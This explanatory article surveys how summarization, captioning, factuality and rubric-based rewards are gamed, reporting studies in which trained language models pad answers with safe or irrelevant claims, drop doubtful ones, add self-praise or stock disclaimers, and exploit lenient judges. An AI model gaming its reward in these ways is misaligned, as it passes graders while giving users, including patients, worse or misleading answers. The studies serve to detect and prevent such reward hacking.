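Mu and Lim tried to get high scores with text that nobody would accept as a summary. They trained a network to predict which words of an article would appear in its reference summary. A simple program then searched the article for the longest unbroken runs of those words and joined them. One output included the sentence "Pietersen scored 170 for Surrey in The."

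| System | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimCLS, the strongest real system compared | 46.67 | 22.15 | 43.54 |
| Fragments of at least three words | 46.71 | 20.39 | 43.56 |
| Fragments of at least two words | 48.18 | 19.84 | 45.35 |

Allowing shorter fragments raised ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-L because the program could use more of the predicted words. It lowered ROUGE-2 because each join between fragments is likely to produce a word pair that is not in the reference. The two-word version also came second on METEOR.

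Predicting which words matter is part of summarizing, so these outputs had some value. But the attack does not turn the words into sentences, a step that ROUGE-1 does not measure and ROUGE-L measures only loosely.

An even simpler output, a single full stop, exploited BERTScore, which uses a neural network to judge how similar the words of two texts are in meaning. The full stop scored about 0.89 on average against any natural sentence, slightly more than SimCLS. This exploit depends on faulty measurement, since a correct estimate of similarity would be close to zero. Mu and Lim then combined the two attacks by putting a long string of meaningless symbols before the fragments. The network behind BERTScore processes only the first 512 tokens (words or pieces of words), so it processed only the symbols, while ROUGE ignored the symbols and counted the fragments. The two-word version had the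 second-best average rank across ROUGE, METEOR and BERTScore, behind SimCLS.

A check for long runs of symbols would catch the combined attack, but the fragments are harder to screen out. When Mu and Lim compared the grammatical relations in each output with those in the reference, the attack ranked below SimCLS but above two of the six real systems. An automatic grammar corrector did better, ranking the attack last.

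### SPICE and repeated phrases in captions

Image captioning needs a score that gives credit for correct descriptions in unexpected words, so *SPICE* (2016) proposed comparing the content of captions rather than their wording. A parser turns each caption into a scene graph, which lists its objects, their attributes and the relations between them. "A red bus on a street" becomes four items: bus, street, bus–red and bus–on–street. SPICE merges the scene graphs of all the reference captions into one and computes the F1 of the matching items (*Are metrics measuring what they should?*, 2022), without using the image.

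Merging the references favors detailed captions. Suppose the merged graph has 15 items and a caption has four, all correct. Precision is 100% but recall is only 27%, so F1 is 8/19, or 0.42. Two more correct items raise it to 12/21, or 0.57. Even adding one doubtful item to the four-item caption raises the expected F1 if the item's chance of being right is above 21%.

Repetition, however, does not lower a SPICE score. If a caption mentions a bus on a street three times, the set of items still contains bus–on–street only once, so neither precision nor recall changes. The same repetition would lower BLEU's precision. Word order and grammar affect SPICE only when they change what the parser extracts. The survey *Visual Relationship Detection using Scene Graphs* (2020) notes that a model could game SPICE by getting the objects, attributes and relations right and neglecting grammar.

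This is roughly what happened when Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2016) used SPICE as a reward in *Improved Image Captioning via Policy Gradient optimization of SPIDEr*. They trained a captioning network on COCO, a collection of photographs with at least five human captions each. The network's captions became very detailed but often repetitive. For a photograph of a fire truck, the output included "on a street with a bus on the street with a bus" and continued until it reached the 30-word limit.

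SPICE agreed with human ratings better than earlier scores did and ranked human captions above those of competing systems, so it seemed safe to use. Liu and colleagues distinguished two conditions: a score should rate good captions highly, and the captions it rates highly should be good. SPICE failed because it met only the first. Training tests the second by producing captions unlike any in the original comparison.

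### Why adding CIDEr helped

To discourage the repetition, Liu and colleagues added CIDEr, which Vedantam, Zitnick and Parikh (2014), in *CIDEr*, designed to measure how closely a caption resembles what most people write about an image. CIDEr represents a caption as a vector, a list of numbers with one entry for each n-gram. As *Vision-Based Natural Language Scene Understanding for Autonomous Driving* (2026) gives the formula, each entry is the n-gram's share of the caption multiplied by

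log(number of images / number of images whose references contain the n-gram)

Phrases that appear in captions of every image therefore count for little. The score for one reference is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors:

cosine = (c · s) / (|c| × |s|)

Here c is the caption's vector, s is the reference's vector, and the bars stand for a vector's length. CIDEr averages this over the references and over n-grams of one to four words.

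Repeating a phrase changes the relative weights in the caption's vector and makes it less similar to the reference vector. If a caption and a reference both consist of the same two words, equally weighted and used once each, the cosine for single words is 1. If the caption uses one of those words five times, the cosine falls to 0.83. Repetition also lowers the similarity for longer n-grams, because joining one copy of a phrase to the next creates sequences that no reference contains.

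Liu and colleagues added the two scores with equal weight and called the sum SPIDEr. Their trained systems scored about 1.0 on CIDEr, and SPICE cannot exceed 1. If repetition cut CIDEr in half, SPICE would have to rise by 0.5 to make up for it. The network trained on SPIDEr described the same photograph as "a red fire truck is on a city street".

They also asked people to rate captions for 492 images, with three raters for each. The share of acceptable captions was 4 percentage points higher after training on SPIDEr than after training on a mixture of BLEU, CIDEr, METEOR and ROUGE, even though the mixture led to higher scores on all four of those metrics. Training by imitation alone did worse than either, with 38% of captions acceptable, compared with 87% of human captions. The researchers left the SPICE-only network out of these ratings, so the evidence that adding CIDEr stopped the repetition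 comes from sample captions.

One weakness of CIDEr is that its cosine depends on proportions, so writing a whole caption twice leaves the score for single words unchanged. For the public COCO evaluation, Vedantam and colleagues supplied a modified version, CIDEr-D, which clips repeated n-grams and treats different forms of a word as different words. It also multiplies the score by e^(−d²/72), where d is the difference in length between caption and reference. A caption six words longer or shorter than the reference keeps 61% of its score, and one twelve words off keeps 14%.

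CIDEr-D's length penalty can encourage repetition when references are long. Suppose a reference has 24 different words of equal weight and a caption contains 12 of them, once each. Counting single words only, the cosine is 0.71, which the length penalty cuts to 0.10. Repeating one of the words twelve more times lowers the cosine to 0.18 but removes the penalty, so the score nearly doubles. Oliveira dos Santos (2021) reported in *CIDEr-R* that models optimized on CIDEr-D wrote captions of about the right length, but partly by using the same word several times. Models trained on CIDEr-R, a revised score, wrote descriptive captions instead.

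## Paying for the share of true claims

SPICE breaks a caption into small items and checks each one against human captions. Developers check long answers for factual errors in a similar way, although they usually have no reference answer. A language model splits the answer into short claims that each state one fact. A search retrieves documents about each claim, and a model decides whether they support it. The factual precision of the answer is S/T, where S is the number of supported claims and T is the total number of claims.

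FActScore, published in 2023, applies this method to biographies and checks claims against Wikipedia. VeriScore, from 2024, counts only claims that a source could confirm or refute, and checks them with a web search. Both mainly measure precision because measuring recall would require a list of every fact that belongs in the answer.

### One claim or twenty

An answer that makes one safe claim, such as that a politician is a human being, has a precision of 1.0. An answer with 20 claims, 18 of them true, is far more useful but has a precision of 0.9. Its author could raise that score by deleting any claim with less than a 90% chance of being true. Finley could have raised the precision of his warnings in the same way, by dropping those least likely to be correct.

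A smoothed version of the score, S/(T + 1), avoids division by zero when an answer contains no claims. It has the same effect as adding one false claim to every answer, which hurts short answers most:

| Answer | S | T | S/T | S/(T + 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One safe claim | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Seven safe claims | 7 | 7 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| Twenty claims, two of them false | 18 | 20 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
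| The same, plus 20 safe claims off the question | 38 | 40 | 0.95 | 0.93 |

Smoothing stops a single safe claim from beating the long answer when the model is usually right, although seven safe claims still do. It protects less when the model is often wrong. If only 9 of the 20 claims were true, the long answer would score 0.43 and a single safe claim would score 0.50. Neither version accounts for relevance, so the padded answer in the last row gets the highest smoothed score.

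### Short answers and obvious claims

Models do learn to leave things out. In *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a 14-billion-parameter model on several mixtures of factual rewards. In one mixture, the only factual reward was the average truthfulness of the answer's claims, as estimated by a model trained on fact-checked claims. On questions drawn from Wikipedia, precision rose from 0.435 to 0.724 while recall fell from 0.661 to 0.369. Recall was the number of supported claims divided by 32, capped at 1. On two other benchmarks, recall rose slightly.

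All the mixtures also penalized long answers, but that penalty alone does not explain the lost recall, because recall rose slightly under another mixture. That mixture gave half of the factual weight to a checklist of verified facts that the base model had been able to produce. Precision reached 0.552 and recall reached 0.681.

Obvious claims can raise precision without shortening the answer. *CORE* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) trained models to write biographies full of statements that would be true of almost anyone. The FActScore of Mistral-7B, a small open model, rose from 54.0% to 83.0%. GPT-2, a much weaker model from 2019, reached 82.2% with the same training. Mistral scored 78.0% when trained to repeat easy facts in different words.

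Their repair selects claims before checking them. It drops any claim that another selected claim already implies, and gives each remaining claim the weight

weight = −log P(claim | generic facts)

where the generic facts are statements such as "this is a person". A claim that follows from them has a probability close to 1 and a weight close to zero, so the filter discards it. With the filter, Mistral's obvious biographies scored 36.2%, its repetitive ones 21.9% and GPT-2's obvious ones 0.7%, while Mistral's ordinary biographies lost only about four points. A surprising fact about the wrong subject would still count, unless the weights also included relevance, an option that Jiang and colleagues describe.

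### Adding detail and relevance

Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, encountered the problem of relevance in early training runs at Meta. When they asked a model who Leon Wildes was, it replied that he was an immigration attorney, said that details of his work were not readily available, and continued with a long series of correct facts about immigration law. They therefore designed a reward with three terms:

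reward = S/(T + 1) + λ × log(1 + S) + μ × J

The first term is smoothed precision. The second rewards detail, using a logarithm so that each further supported claim adds less to the score than the one before. J is 1 if a judge prefers the answer to the base model's, and 0 otherwise. An answer in the wrong format scores −1 instead.

The researchers started with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which also served as the judge during training. They first trained it to imitate the most precise of its own ten answers to each of about 3,000 questions. They then trained it on about 4,000 more questions using a variant of GRPO, with four answers per question. To make this practical, they cut VeriScore's time per answer from two minutes to under five seconds.

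The table gives averages over six benchmarks. The win rate is the share of comparisons in which a stronger judge, GPT-4o, preferred the trained model's answer to the base model's.

| Reward | λ | μ | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | – | – | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Precision | 0 | 0 | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
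| Precision and detail | 0.01 | 0 | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance | 0 | 0.1 | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three | 0.01 | 0.1 | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| All three, more weight on detail | 0.1 | 0.1 | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

Training on precision alone raised it by 24.7 points, 10.9 of them from the imitation stage. The answers also contained more supported claims than the base model's, so they had not become less detailed. But the judge preferred them only 43.5% of the time, which Chen and colleagues attribute to facts that were less relevant to the question. Adding the detail term raised precision further, although one would expect longer answers to contain more mistakes. The model had added general statements that were true but less relevant, which increase both the number of supported claims (S) and their share of all claims (S/T).

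Adding the relevance term reversed most of this damage. Compared with precision alone, it raised the win rate by 10.9 points and lowered precision by only 1.6 points and supported claims by only one per answer. The larger weight on detail then reversed much of this improvement. It produced 88% more supported claims than the base model, but the win rate fell to 45.7%.

The weights can determine whether adding off-topic claims raises the score. Suppose an answer has 30 supported claims out of 40, and the model adds 20 safe claims that don't address the question. The precision term rises from 0.73 to 0.82, a gain of 0.088. If the digression makes the judge reject an answer it would otherwise have preferred, the model loses 0.1, so the total score falls. With λ = 0.01 the gain is 0.093, still slightly less than the loss. With λ = 0.1 the gain is 0.138, and the score rises even though the judge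 rejects the answer. If the judge would have rejected the answer anyway, digressing doesn't incur the 0.1 loss.

A reward for precision alone can therefore be exploited easily by leaving out doubtful claims or by adding safe ones that do not help answer the question. The detail term reduces the gain from leaving claims out but increases the gain from adding irrelevant ones. Only the relevance term penalizes irrelevant claims, and the penalty has to exceed what those claims add to the score through the other two terms.

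Whether extra detail lowers a win rate also depends on the judge. When Li and colleagues added a term for the number of claims to a FActScore reward, the win rate on one benchmark was 70.3%, compared with 29.6% without it. Their judge ranked answers by factuality and comprehensiveness, so it probably gave more credit for additional facts. Neither group asked people to rate the answers.

In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) found a similar loss of quality when they used VeriScore's share of supported claims as the reward for a different model, Qwen3-8B. The share of false claims in long answers fell from 61.9% to 40.6%, but the model's score on AlpacaEval, a test in which a judge compares answers to general instructions, also fell, from 54.7 to 42.2. The researchers describe the same drift towards irrelevant facts, along with vague, trivially true statements.

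### A reproduction with a tenth of the training

In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (October 2026), Amatya, Setty and colleagues tried to reproduce the Meta result with the same base model. Precision rose by only 1.1 points on biographies and 2.8 points on fact-seeking instructions, compared with published gains of 21.2 and 19.5 points on these kinds of question. The number of supported claims fell slightly on both.

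The run by Amatya and colleagues had 400 training steps, about 11% of the original number, and trained a small add-on to the model instead of all its weights. The average reward barely moved, from 0.704 in the first 80 steps to 0.718 in the last 80. A run that hardly raises the reward cannot show what happens when a model optimizes the formula thoroughly. Amatya and colleagues also conclude that their result puts a limit on what a tenth of the training can achieve but leaves open what the full method can do. The first run omitted the relevance term, but a second run that included it gave much the same results, so the term had no measurable benefit with this little training.

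Among the study's biographies, the average reward rose with the number of true but irrelevant claims. When asked about the garden designer Diego Suarez, the model wrote that it might not have any information about him and then described what garden designers do. The precision term for this answer was 0.93. Since the relevance term can add at most 0.1, a relevant biography would need a precision term above 0.83 to score higher.

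However, there is no clear sign that the short training taught the model to digress. Every trained model that wrote long answers included irrelevant claims in 36% to 46% of its biographies, even when the rewards were quite different. When the researchers stopped counting irrelevant claims as supported, precision on biographies fell by 4 points for this model and 7 for the untrained one. On the instructions, it fell by 15 points for this model and 13 for the untrained one.

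Some of the uncertainty comes from measurement and would affect any formula that uses S and T. Two of the researchers checked 300 claims by hand. Where they agreed with each other, they confirmed 97% of the claims VeriScore accepted but only 65% of its rejections, so measured precision is probably too low. The source of evidence mattered even more, since checking biographies against the subject's Wikipedia article instead of a web search lowered precision by about 20 points for every model that wrote at length.

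### Full reward or none

*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* also tested a reward without partial credit. An answer scores 1 if it admits ignorance or if a model finds no contradiction between it and the retrieved documents, and 0 otherwise. Padding cannot raise this reward, because adding true claims to a flawed answer still leaves it at 0. But replacing a risky claim with a safe but irrelevant one can still raise the expected reward, and leaving claims out raises it a lot. If each claim has a 95% chance of being true, independently of the others, an answer with 20 claims scores 1 only 36% of the time, compared with 95% for an answer with a single claim.

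After training, the model made fewer false claims and almost as many true ones. In biographies, the average number of claims fell from 30.0 to 13.6, while the number of correct claims fell only from 8.8 to 8.6. The share of false claims in long answers fell to 37.5%, lower than with the VeriScore reward, and the AlpacaEval score was almost unchanged at 53.9. The formula may not be the only reason for these results, because the researchers planned to stop training if performance on any general benchmark fell by more than 10%.

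The researchers also compared different strengths of the KL penalty and found that a coefficient of 0.001 led to very short, uninformative answers. Raising it to 0.003 kept the answers informative, because the base model rarely wrote such short ones and the penalty for moving towards them now outweighed the gain in reward.

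## Rubric coverage: paying for every item mentioned

Factual precision depends only on the claims an answer makes, so a model can score well while leaving out what the question asked for. A rubric lists what the answer to one question should contain, as a set of weighted criteria, and a judge (a language model) decides whether the answer meets each one. Developers use rubrics as rewards for medical advice, scientific explanations and other tasks where no program can check the answer.

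### From a checklist to a number

Suppose someone asks whether allergies can cause a cough and which medicine would help. A simple rubric might have four criteria:

| Criterion | Weight | Judge's decision |
|---|---|---|
| Says that allergies can cause coughing | 5 | met |
| Names an antihistamine | 3 | met |
| Explains how mucus from the nose causes the cough | 2 | not met |
| Advises seeing a doctor if the cough persists | 2 | not met |

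The usual reward is the weighted share of criteria that the answer meets:

coverage = weight of criteria met / weight of all criteria = 8/12 = 0.67

This score is a form of recall, with a denominator fixed before the model writes anything, and the formula does not include the answer's length. Adding a paragraph on the history of antihistamines would leave the score at 0.67, and so would adding a false statement about them. Adding a sentence that recommends a doctor would raise it to 0.83. Any sentence with some chance of meeting another criterion therefore raises the expected score, just as any extra tornado warning raised Finley's expected recall.

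Rubric criteria for what an answer should avoid usually carry little weight. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) classified 12,956 criteria from RubricHub, a large collection of rubrics written by language models. Presence criteria, which require the answer to include something, carried 90.2% of the weight. Absence criteria, which require it to avoid errors or some unwanted content, carried 8.6%. In HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with physician-written rubrics, the shares were 76.1% and 22.5%. The researchers point out that a rubric's author can list the facts an answer should mention, but can hardly list every way it could be misleading or bloated.

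Longer answers can raise coverage even without training. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models*, asked two models for concise, default and detailed answers to 406 clinical scenarios, and both models' rubric scores rose with length. The median length rose from about 500 characters for concise answers to about 1,900 for detailed ones in one model, and from about 800 to about 2,500 in the other.

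*Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) found evidence that longer answers scored higher because they covered more criteria, not because the judges favored length itself, which would produce the same pattern. Within a single question, longer answers did score higher with all six judges it tested. But one model's answers were 2.3 times as long as another's, and their average scores were almost identical, at 0.875 and 0.868.

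### When the judge is wrong

Mahmoud and colleagues used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, on medical and scientific questions with rubrics from RubricHub. In some runs the training judge was GPT-4o-mini, which was cheap and fairly unreliable. In others it was GPT-OSS-120B, which agreed with stronger models on about 92% of criteria. A panel of three frontier models graded the same answers against the same rubrics, but these grades were not used in training.

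With the weak judge, the training reward rose sharply while the panel's score rose much less. In medicine, the panel's score rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250, then slipped to 0.36 by step 450. The researchers also looked at the criteria that the training judge had just begun to credit. In medicine, all three panel members rejected 39% of these new credits by weight early in training and 65% by the end. In science, the share rose from 63% to 75%. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 28% in both subjects, with no upward trend.

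The judge gave credit mistakenly in three main ways. It accepted part of a requirement with several parts (36%), credited a point that the answer never stated (35%), or accepted something on roughly the right topic (29%). The strong judge made the same kinds of mistake in similar proportions, but only about a seventh as many.

These are measurement errors, and no formula can fix them because no calculation on the judge's decisions can separate the mistaken ones from the correct ones. Different weights would only change how much a mistaken "yes" affects the score.

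Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, studied such faults by creating them deliberately. Their system, CHERRL, uses the reward

reward = rubric score + 0.5 × b

where b is 1 if the answer has a chosen feature, such as certain words, a blessing or praise of itself, and 0 otherwise. Since the researchers recorded both parts, they could see when a model began to chase the bonus. This happened in six of eight runs, and the rubric score then stalled or fell while the reward kept rising. The model trained with a bonus for self-praise on medical questions scored 36.1 on HealthBench, compared with 47.4 after training without a bonus and 42.8 before any training.

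On medical questions, the model learned to exploit the bonus for blessings after about 68 steps and the one for self-praise after about 460. Early in training, blessings were about as common in good answers as in poor ones, while self-praise was more common in poor ones. Training on the rubric score therefore probably suppressed self-praise at first. In the two runs without hacking, the rewarded feature may have been too rare for the model to discover in time.

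Since the formula cannot correct the judge, the remaining options are to use a better judge or stop training earlier. Mahmoud and colleagues found a way to choose the stopping point without a panel. They had the policy write answers with the rubric in its prompt, then measured how much less probability the same policy assigned to those answers without the rubric. In all four main runs, this gap reached its minimum within 100 steps of the point where the panel's score peaked.

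### When the rubric is incomplete

A better judge did not solve the whole problem. Mahmoud and colleagues asked the panel to compare the base model's medical answers with those of the model trained under the strong judge. When the panel members used the rubric, they preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions. When they judged the answers without it, they preferred the base model on 78.4%. They also rated the answers from 1 to 7 without the rubric:

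| Quality rated | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The same three models judged both ways, so the reversal cannot be due to a weak judge misreading the criteria. The trained model had improved at what the rubric measured. It met 42.5% of presence criteria by weight, up from 27.6%, while its score on absence criteria fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The largest gain was on safety disclaimers, from 25.6% to 60.4%. Disclaimers are an especially easy way to earn credit, since advice to consult a doctor fits almost any medical answer.

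Average answer length rose from 2,086 to 5,778 characters, and the number of false claims rose too. For a given question, answers that met more presence criteria contained more false claims, but the share of claims that were false was no higher. The answers seem to have contained more mistakes mainly because they contained more claims. Under the rating instructions, the factual correctness score also depended on the number of errors, with no adjustment for length, so a long answer could lose points without being less reliable per sentence.

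Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) saw something similar in *From Refuse to Richness* when they trained Qwen3-4B on rubric coverage alone. The average number of factual sentences per answer rose from 16 to 36, and the share of answers with no unsupported sentences fell from 21.4% to 9.7%. If each sentence independently had a 91% chance of being supported, 22% of 16-sentence answers would have no unsupported sentences, but only 3% of 36-sentence answers would. The observed 9.7% is higher than 3%, so this rough calculation suggests that individual sentences had not become less reliable.

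The same training raised the model's win rate in creative writing against a fixed competitor from 20.8% to 37.6%. Added material may do less harm in a story than in medical advice. A second model's win rate rose only from 4.6% to 5.6%.

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, replacing the weak judge with the strong one reduced the fall in overall quality from 2.26 to 0.95 points in medicine and from 1.65 to 0.31 in science. The rubric's design accounts for at most the remaining fall, because the strong judge still made mistakes. Language models gave all these quality ratings, so it remains untested how patients or doctors would rate the longer answers.

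A model can also list items instead of reasoning. *LongTraceRL* (2026) trained a model to answer questions about long documents and found that rubric credit for wrong answers pushed it towards listing names that resembled the expected ones. The model averaged 57.1 across benchmarks when trained this way, compared with 59.0 when only correct answers could earn that credit.

### Adding precision to the reward

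In *Eat Your Precision*, Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026) tried to remove the incentive for padding by combining coverage with a measure of precision. To calculate precision, they used four steps to decide which parts of an answer were necessary.

1. A language model splits the answer into units of about one sentence each, leaving out greetings and headings.
2. For every criterion the answer meets, a judge identifies the sentences that helped to meet it. Each criterion has one point of credit, which these sentences share equally.
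3. The judge sets a threshold for the answer as a whole. A sentence counts as necessary if its total credit reaches the threshold.
4. The judge separately checks whether each sentence is factually correct. One error makes the whole sentence incorrect.

Precision is the number of sentences that are both necessary and correct, divided by the total number of sentences. Suppose an answer has five sentences. Only the first meets criterion A, so it gets 1 point. The second, third and fourth each meet criterion B, so they get a third of a point each. The fourth is also the only one to meet criterion C, which brings its score to 1.33. The fifth meets no criteria. With a threshold of 0.5, the first and fourth sentences are necessary, and if both are correct, precision is 2/5.

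The reward is the F-beta score of precision (P) and coverage (R), with coverage serving as recall. Padding an answer lowers this score. For example, an answer with a coverage of 0.36 in which 13 of 50 sentences count towards precision has an F1 of 0.30. Ten more sentences that add nothing would leave coverage at 0.36 but lower precision from 0.26 to 0.22 and F1 to 0.27.

Ryu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on 12,519 medical questions from RubricHub. A stronger model, GPT-5.4, then graded answers to 1,391 other questions. To calculate the win rate, it compared each answer with the base model's, without seeing the rubric.

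| Reward | Coverage | Precision | Win rate | Length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 22.6% | 46.6% | – | 2,432 |
| Standard coverage | 35.7% | 25.5% | 3.1% | 9,195 |
| Coverage with two general criteria | 37.6% | 27.6% | 4.3% | 8,457 |
| Coverage with heavier absence criteria | 36.4% | 24.2% | 8.5% | 9,106 |
| OnlineRubrics | 38.7% | 26.8% | 10.6% | 8,736 |
| Preference over the base model | 27.5% | 47.5% | 65.4% | 3,584 |
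| F1, each sentence judged directly | 33.8% | 47.7% | 44.0% | 4,312 |
| F1, with shared credit | 32.5% | 53.2% | 68.0% | 3,533 |

Standard coverage made the answers almost four times as long, and the judge preferred them to the base model's only 3.1% of the time. The longer answers probably averaged close to the training limit of 2,000 tokens. When asked about an allergic cough, the model trained with standard coverage gave a complete answer, ended it with "Stay well!" and then started answering again more than once. OnlineRubrics, which keeps adding criteria during training, did best among the coverage rewards but still won only 10.6% of comparisons.

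The F1 reward with shared credit kept about three quarters of the gain in coverage, and its answers were less than half as long as those from standard coverage. On HealthBench, which was not used in training, it kept nearly all of the gain, with coverage of 25.2% compared with 25.9% for the standard reward and 13.4% for the base model. The problem was milder in science, where standard coverage produced answers of 4,453 characters with a win rate of 38.6%, while an F-beta reward with β = 1.25 produced answers of 3,038 characters with a win rate of 61.5%.

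These win rates depend heavily on the judge's instructions. In the main comparison, the instructions included rating conciseness and relevance, among other qualities. Under a different set of instructions, the F1 model's win rate rose from 68.0% to 84.8%, and that of another variant, whose answers averaged 6,748 characters, rose from 20.7% to 88.6%. Ryu and colleagues did not report results for the coverage rewards under the second set, so the 3.1% may partly reflect how strictly the judge treated length under the first set.

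The new precision measure is also affected by gaps in the rubric. It counts a true and useful sentence as unnecessary if the sentence meets no criterion, so a warning that the rubric's author forgot to include would now lower the reward instead of leaving it unchanged. This seems to have done little harm in this experiment. Grading without the rubric, GPT-5.4 rated the F1 model's answers higher than those from standard coverage for both completeness (5.73 against 5.34) and safety (6.06 against 4.98).

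Measuring precision by sentence rewards combining sentences, because one long sentence can meet several criteria. Requiring everything in a sentence to be correct counteracts this incentive. When Ryu and colleagues counted each line as a unit, using the simpler method that judges units directly, answers grew from 4,312 to 5,775 characters and the win rate fell from 44.0% to 37.8%.

### Why two more criteria hardly helped

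A simpler fix is to add the missing requirements to the rubric. The reward with two general criteria did this by requiring every part of the answer to be necessary, without repetition or padding, and every claim to be correct. The win rate rose only from 3.1% to 4.3%.

The likely reason is that the two general criteria carry too little weight to offset the gain from padding. The RubricHub questions that Mahmoud and colleagues examined had 26 criteria on average. If all criteria have equal weight, the base model met about 5.9 of them and the model trained on standard coverage met about 9.3. The two general criteria bring the total to 28. A short answer that meets 5.9 of the original criteria and both new ones then scores 0.28, while a padded answer that meets 9.3 of the original criteria and neither new one scores 0.33.

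Each general criterion is also pass or fail. Once an answer has failed the one about padding, more padding doesn't lower its score, and removing half of the padding doesn't raise it. If all sixteen answers to a question fail that criterion, it creates no difference in their scores for GRPO to learn from. Giving more weight to absence criteria doesn't fix this, which may be why it raised the win rate only to 8.5%.

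The version of F1 that judges each sentence directly uses almost the same two criteria. The judge decides whether each sentence is necessary and correct, and the share that pass is the precision, so deleting any superfluous sentence raises the reward a little. This change raised the win rate from 4.3% to 44.0%, and the shared credit for necessity brought it to 68.0%. The judge applied nearly the same criteria in all three cases, so most of the improvement must come from how the formula used the judge's decisions.

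### F1 or a plain average

The reward could also be a plain average of precision (P) and coverage (R), (P + R)/2, so that a one-point gain in either always adds half a point. Under F1, the effect of a gain depends on the current balance between the two. A small increase in precision raises F1 by 2R²/(P + R)² times its size, and for coverage the factor is 2P²/(P + R)².

Standard coverage training ends at a coverage of about 0.36 and a precision of about 0.26. There, F1 gains 0.67 per unit of precision and 0.35 per unit of coverage, so removing padding raises the score more than covering further criteria does. After training on F1, coverage is 0.325 and precision is 0.532, and F1 now gains more from coverage (0.77 per unit) than from precision (0.29). A plain average of the two always gains 0.5 per unit of either, so a policy can keep raising its score by giving up coverage, as long as it gains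 more than a point of precision for every point of coverage it loses.

Ryu and colleagues trained models on both, and on two F-beta rewards that give coverage more weight:

| Reward | Coverage | Precision | Mean F1 | Plain average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 26.2% | 55.3% | 32.8% | 40.8% |
| F1 | 32.5% | 53.2% | 37.5% | 42.9% |
| F-beta, β = 1.25 | 35.8% | 49.0% | 38.6% | 42.4% |
| F-beta, β = 2 | 35.5% | 43.6% | 36.7% | 39.6% |

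(Mean F1 is the average of the F1 scores of individual answers, so it differs from the F1 of the average precision and coverage.)

As expected from the arithmetic, training on the plain average led to higher precision and much lower coverage than training on F1. But the model trained on F1 also had the higher plain average, so training on the plain average did not produce the best trade-off even by that measure. Different incentives alone cannot explain this. The F1 reward may have been easier to learn from, or the training judge may have scored the answers differently from GPT-5.4. The results for β = 2 are also puzzling, because this setting gives coverage the most weight but led to no more coverage than β = 1.25.

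### Subtracting points for length

Developers can also correct a rubric score for length without judging any sentences. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) does this for HealthBench and for HealthBench Professional, a related test of how well models help clinicians. It explains that longer answers have more chances to meet positive criteria, and that developers could use length to raise scores without making answers more useful.

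For HealthBench Professional, the adjustment is

adjusted score = score − 1.47 × (characters − 2,000) / 500

on a scale from 0 to 100. GPT-5.5 scored 57.2 with an average of 3,818 characters, which gives 51.8 after the adjustment. OpenAI estimated the rate by running several of its models at different verbosity settings, so the deduction approximates what a model gains merely by writing more. On HealthBench itself, where the rate is 2.99 points, the adjustment changes the ranking. GPT-5.1 had the highest unadjusted score of five models, 64.2, but its answers averaged 4,222 characters and its adjusted score of 50.9 was the lowest.

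This penalizes adding text in the hope of meeting more criteria. Another 500 characters now raise the score only if they earn more than 1.47 points. In the experiment by Ryu and colleagues, the 6,763 characters that standard coverage added would lose 19.9 points at that rate, more than the 13.1 points of coverage they gained. The F1 model's extra 1,101 characters would lose 3.2 points, less than the 9.9 they gained. The calculation is only illustrative, because the right rate differs between rubric collections. Among OpenAI's own tests it ranges from 0.20 to 3.92 points.

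The length adjustment treats useful and useless sentences of the same length alike, and replacing a true sentence with a false one of equal length doesn't lower the score unless a criterion covers it. Answers under 2,000 characters receive a bonus. If the formula applies down to zero characters, an empty answer would gain 5.9 points on HealthBench Professional and 15.7 on HealthBench Hard, a more difficult version where GPT-5.5 has an adjusted score of 31.5. This matters little for ranking capable models, but it could matter in training, where a weak policy might score higher by giving an empty answer than by attempting one.

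Dividing the score by length would favour short answers far more strongly. Zhao and colleagues report their main score alongside a version multiplied by 2,000 and divided by the number of characters. In that version, a 500-character answer that scored 0.2 rises to 0.8, while a 2,000-character answer that scored 0.6 stays at 0.6.

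## Adding up rubric criteria or requiring them together

Coverage is a weighted sum, so an answer that misses an essential point can recover the lost score by meeting easier criteria. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) gives an example from a training rubric for a patient with neck and abdominal pain after a car accident. The rubric has 32 criteria with a total weight of 233. Listing the warning signs that require urgent care is worth 10 points, while repeating the patient's statement that the pain followed a car accident is worth 8.

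If an answer meets criterion i with probability p_i, and the criterion has weight w_i, the expected reward is

expected reward = (w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + …) / (w₁ + w₂ + …)

Raising p_i by 0.1 adds a tenth of that criterion's share of the total weight to the score, regardless of how hard the improvement was or what else the answer gets right. Deciding correctly whether a patient needs an ambulance takes medical reasoning that a small model often lacks, but almost any model can add a reminder to drink water. If the two criteria have equal weight, a model can easily exploit the rubric by adding the reminder.

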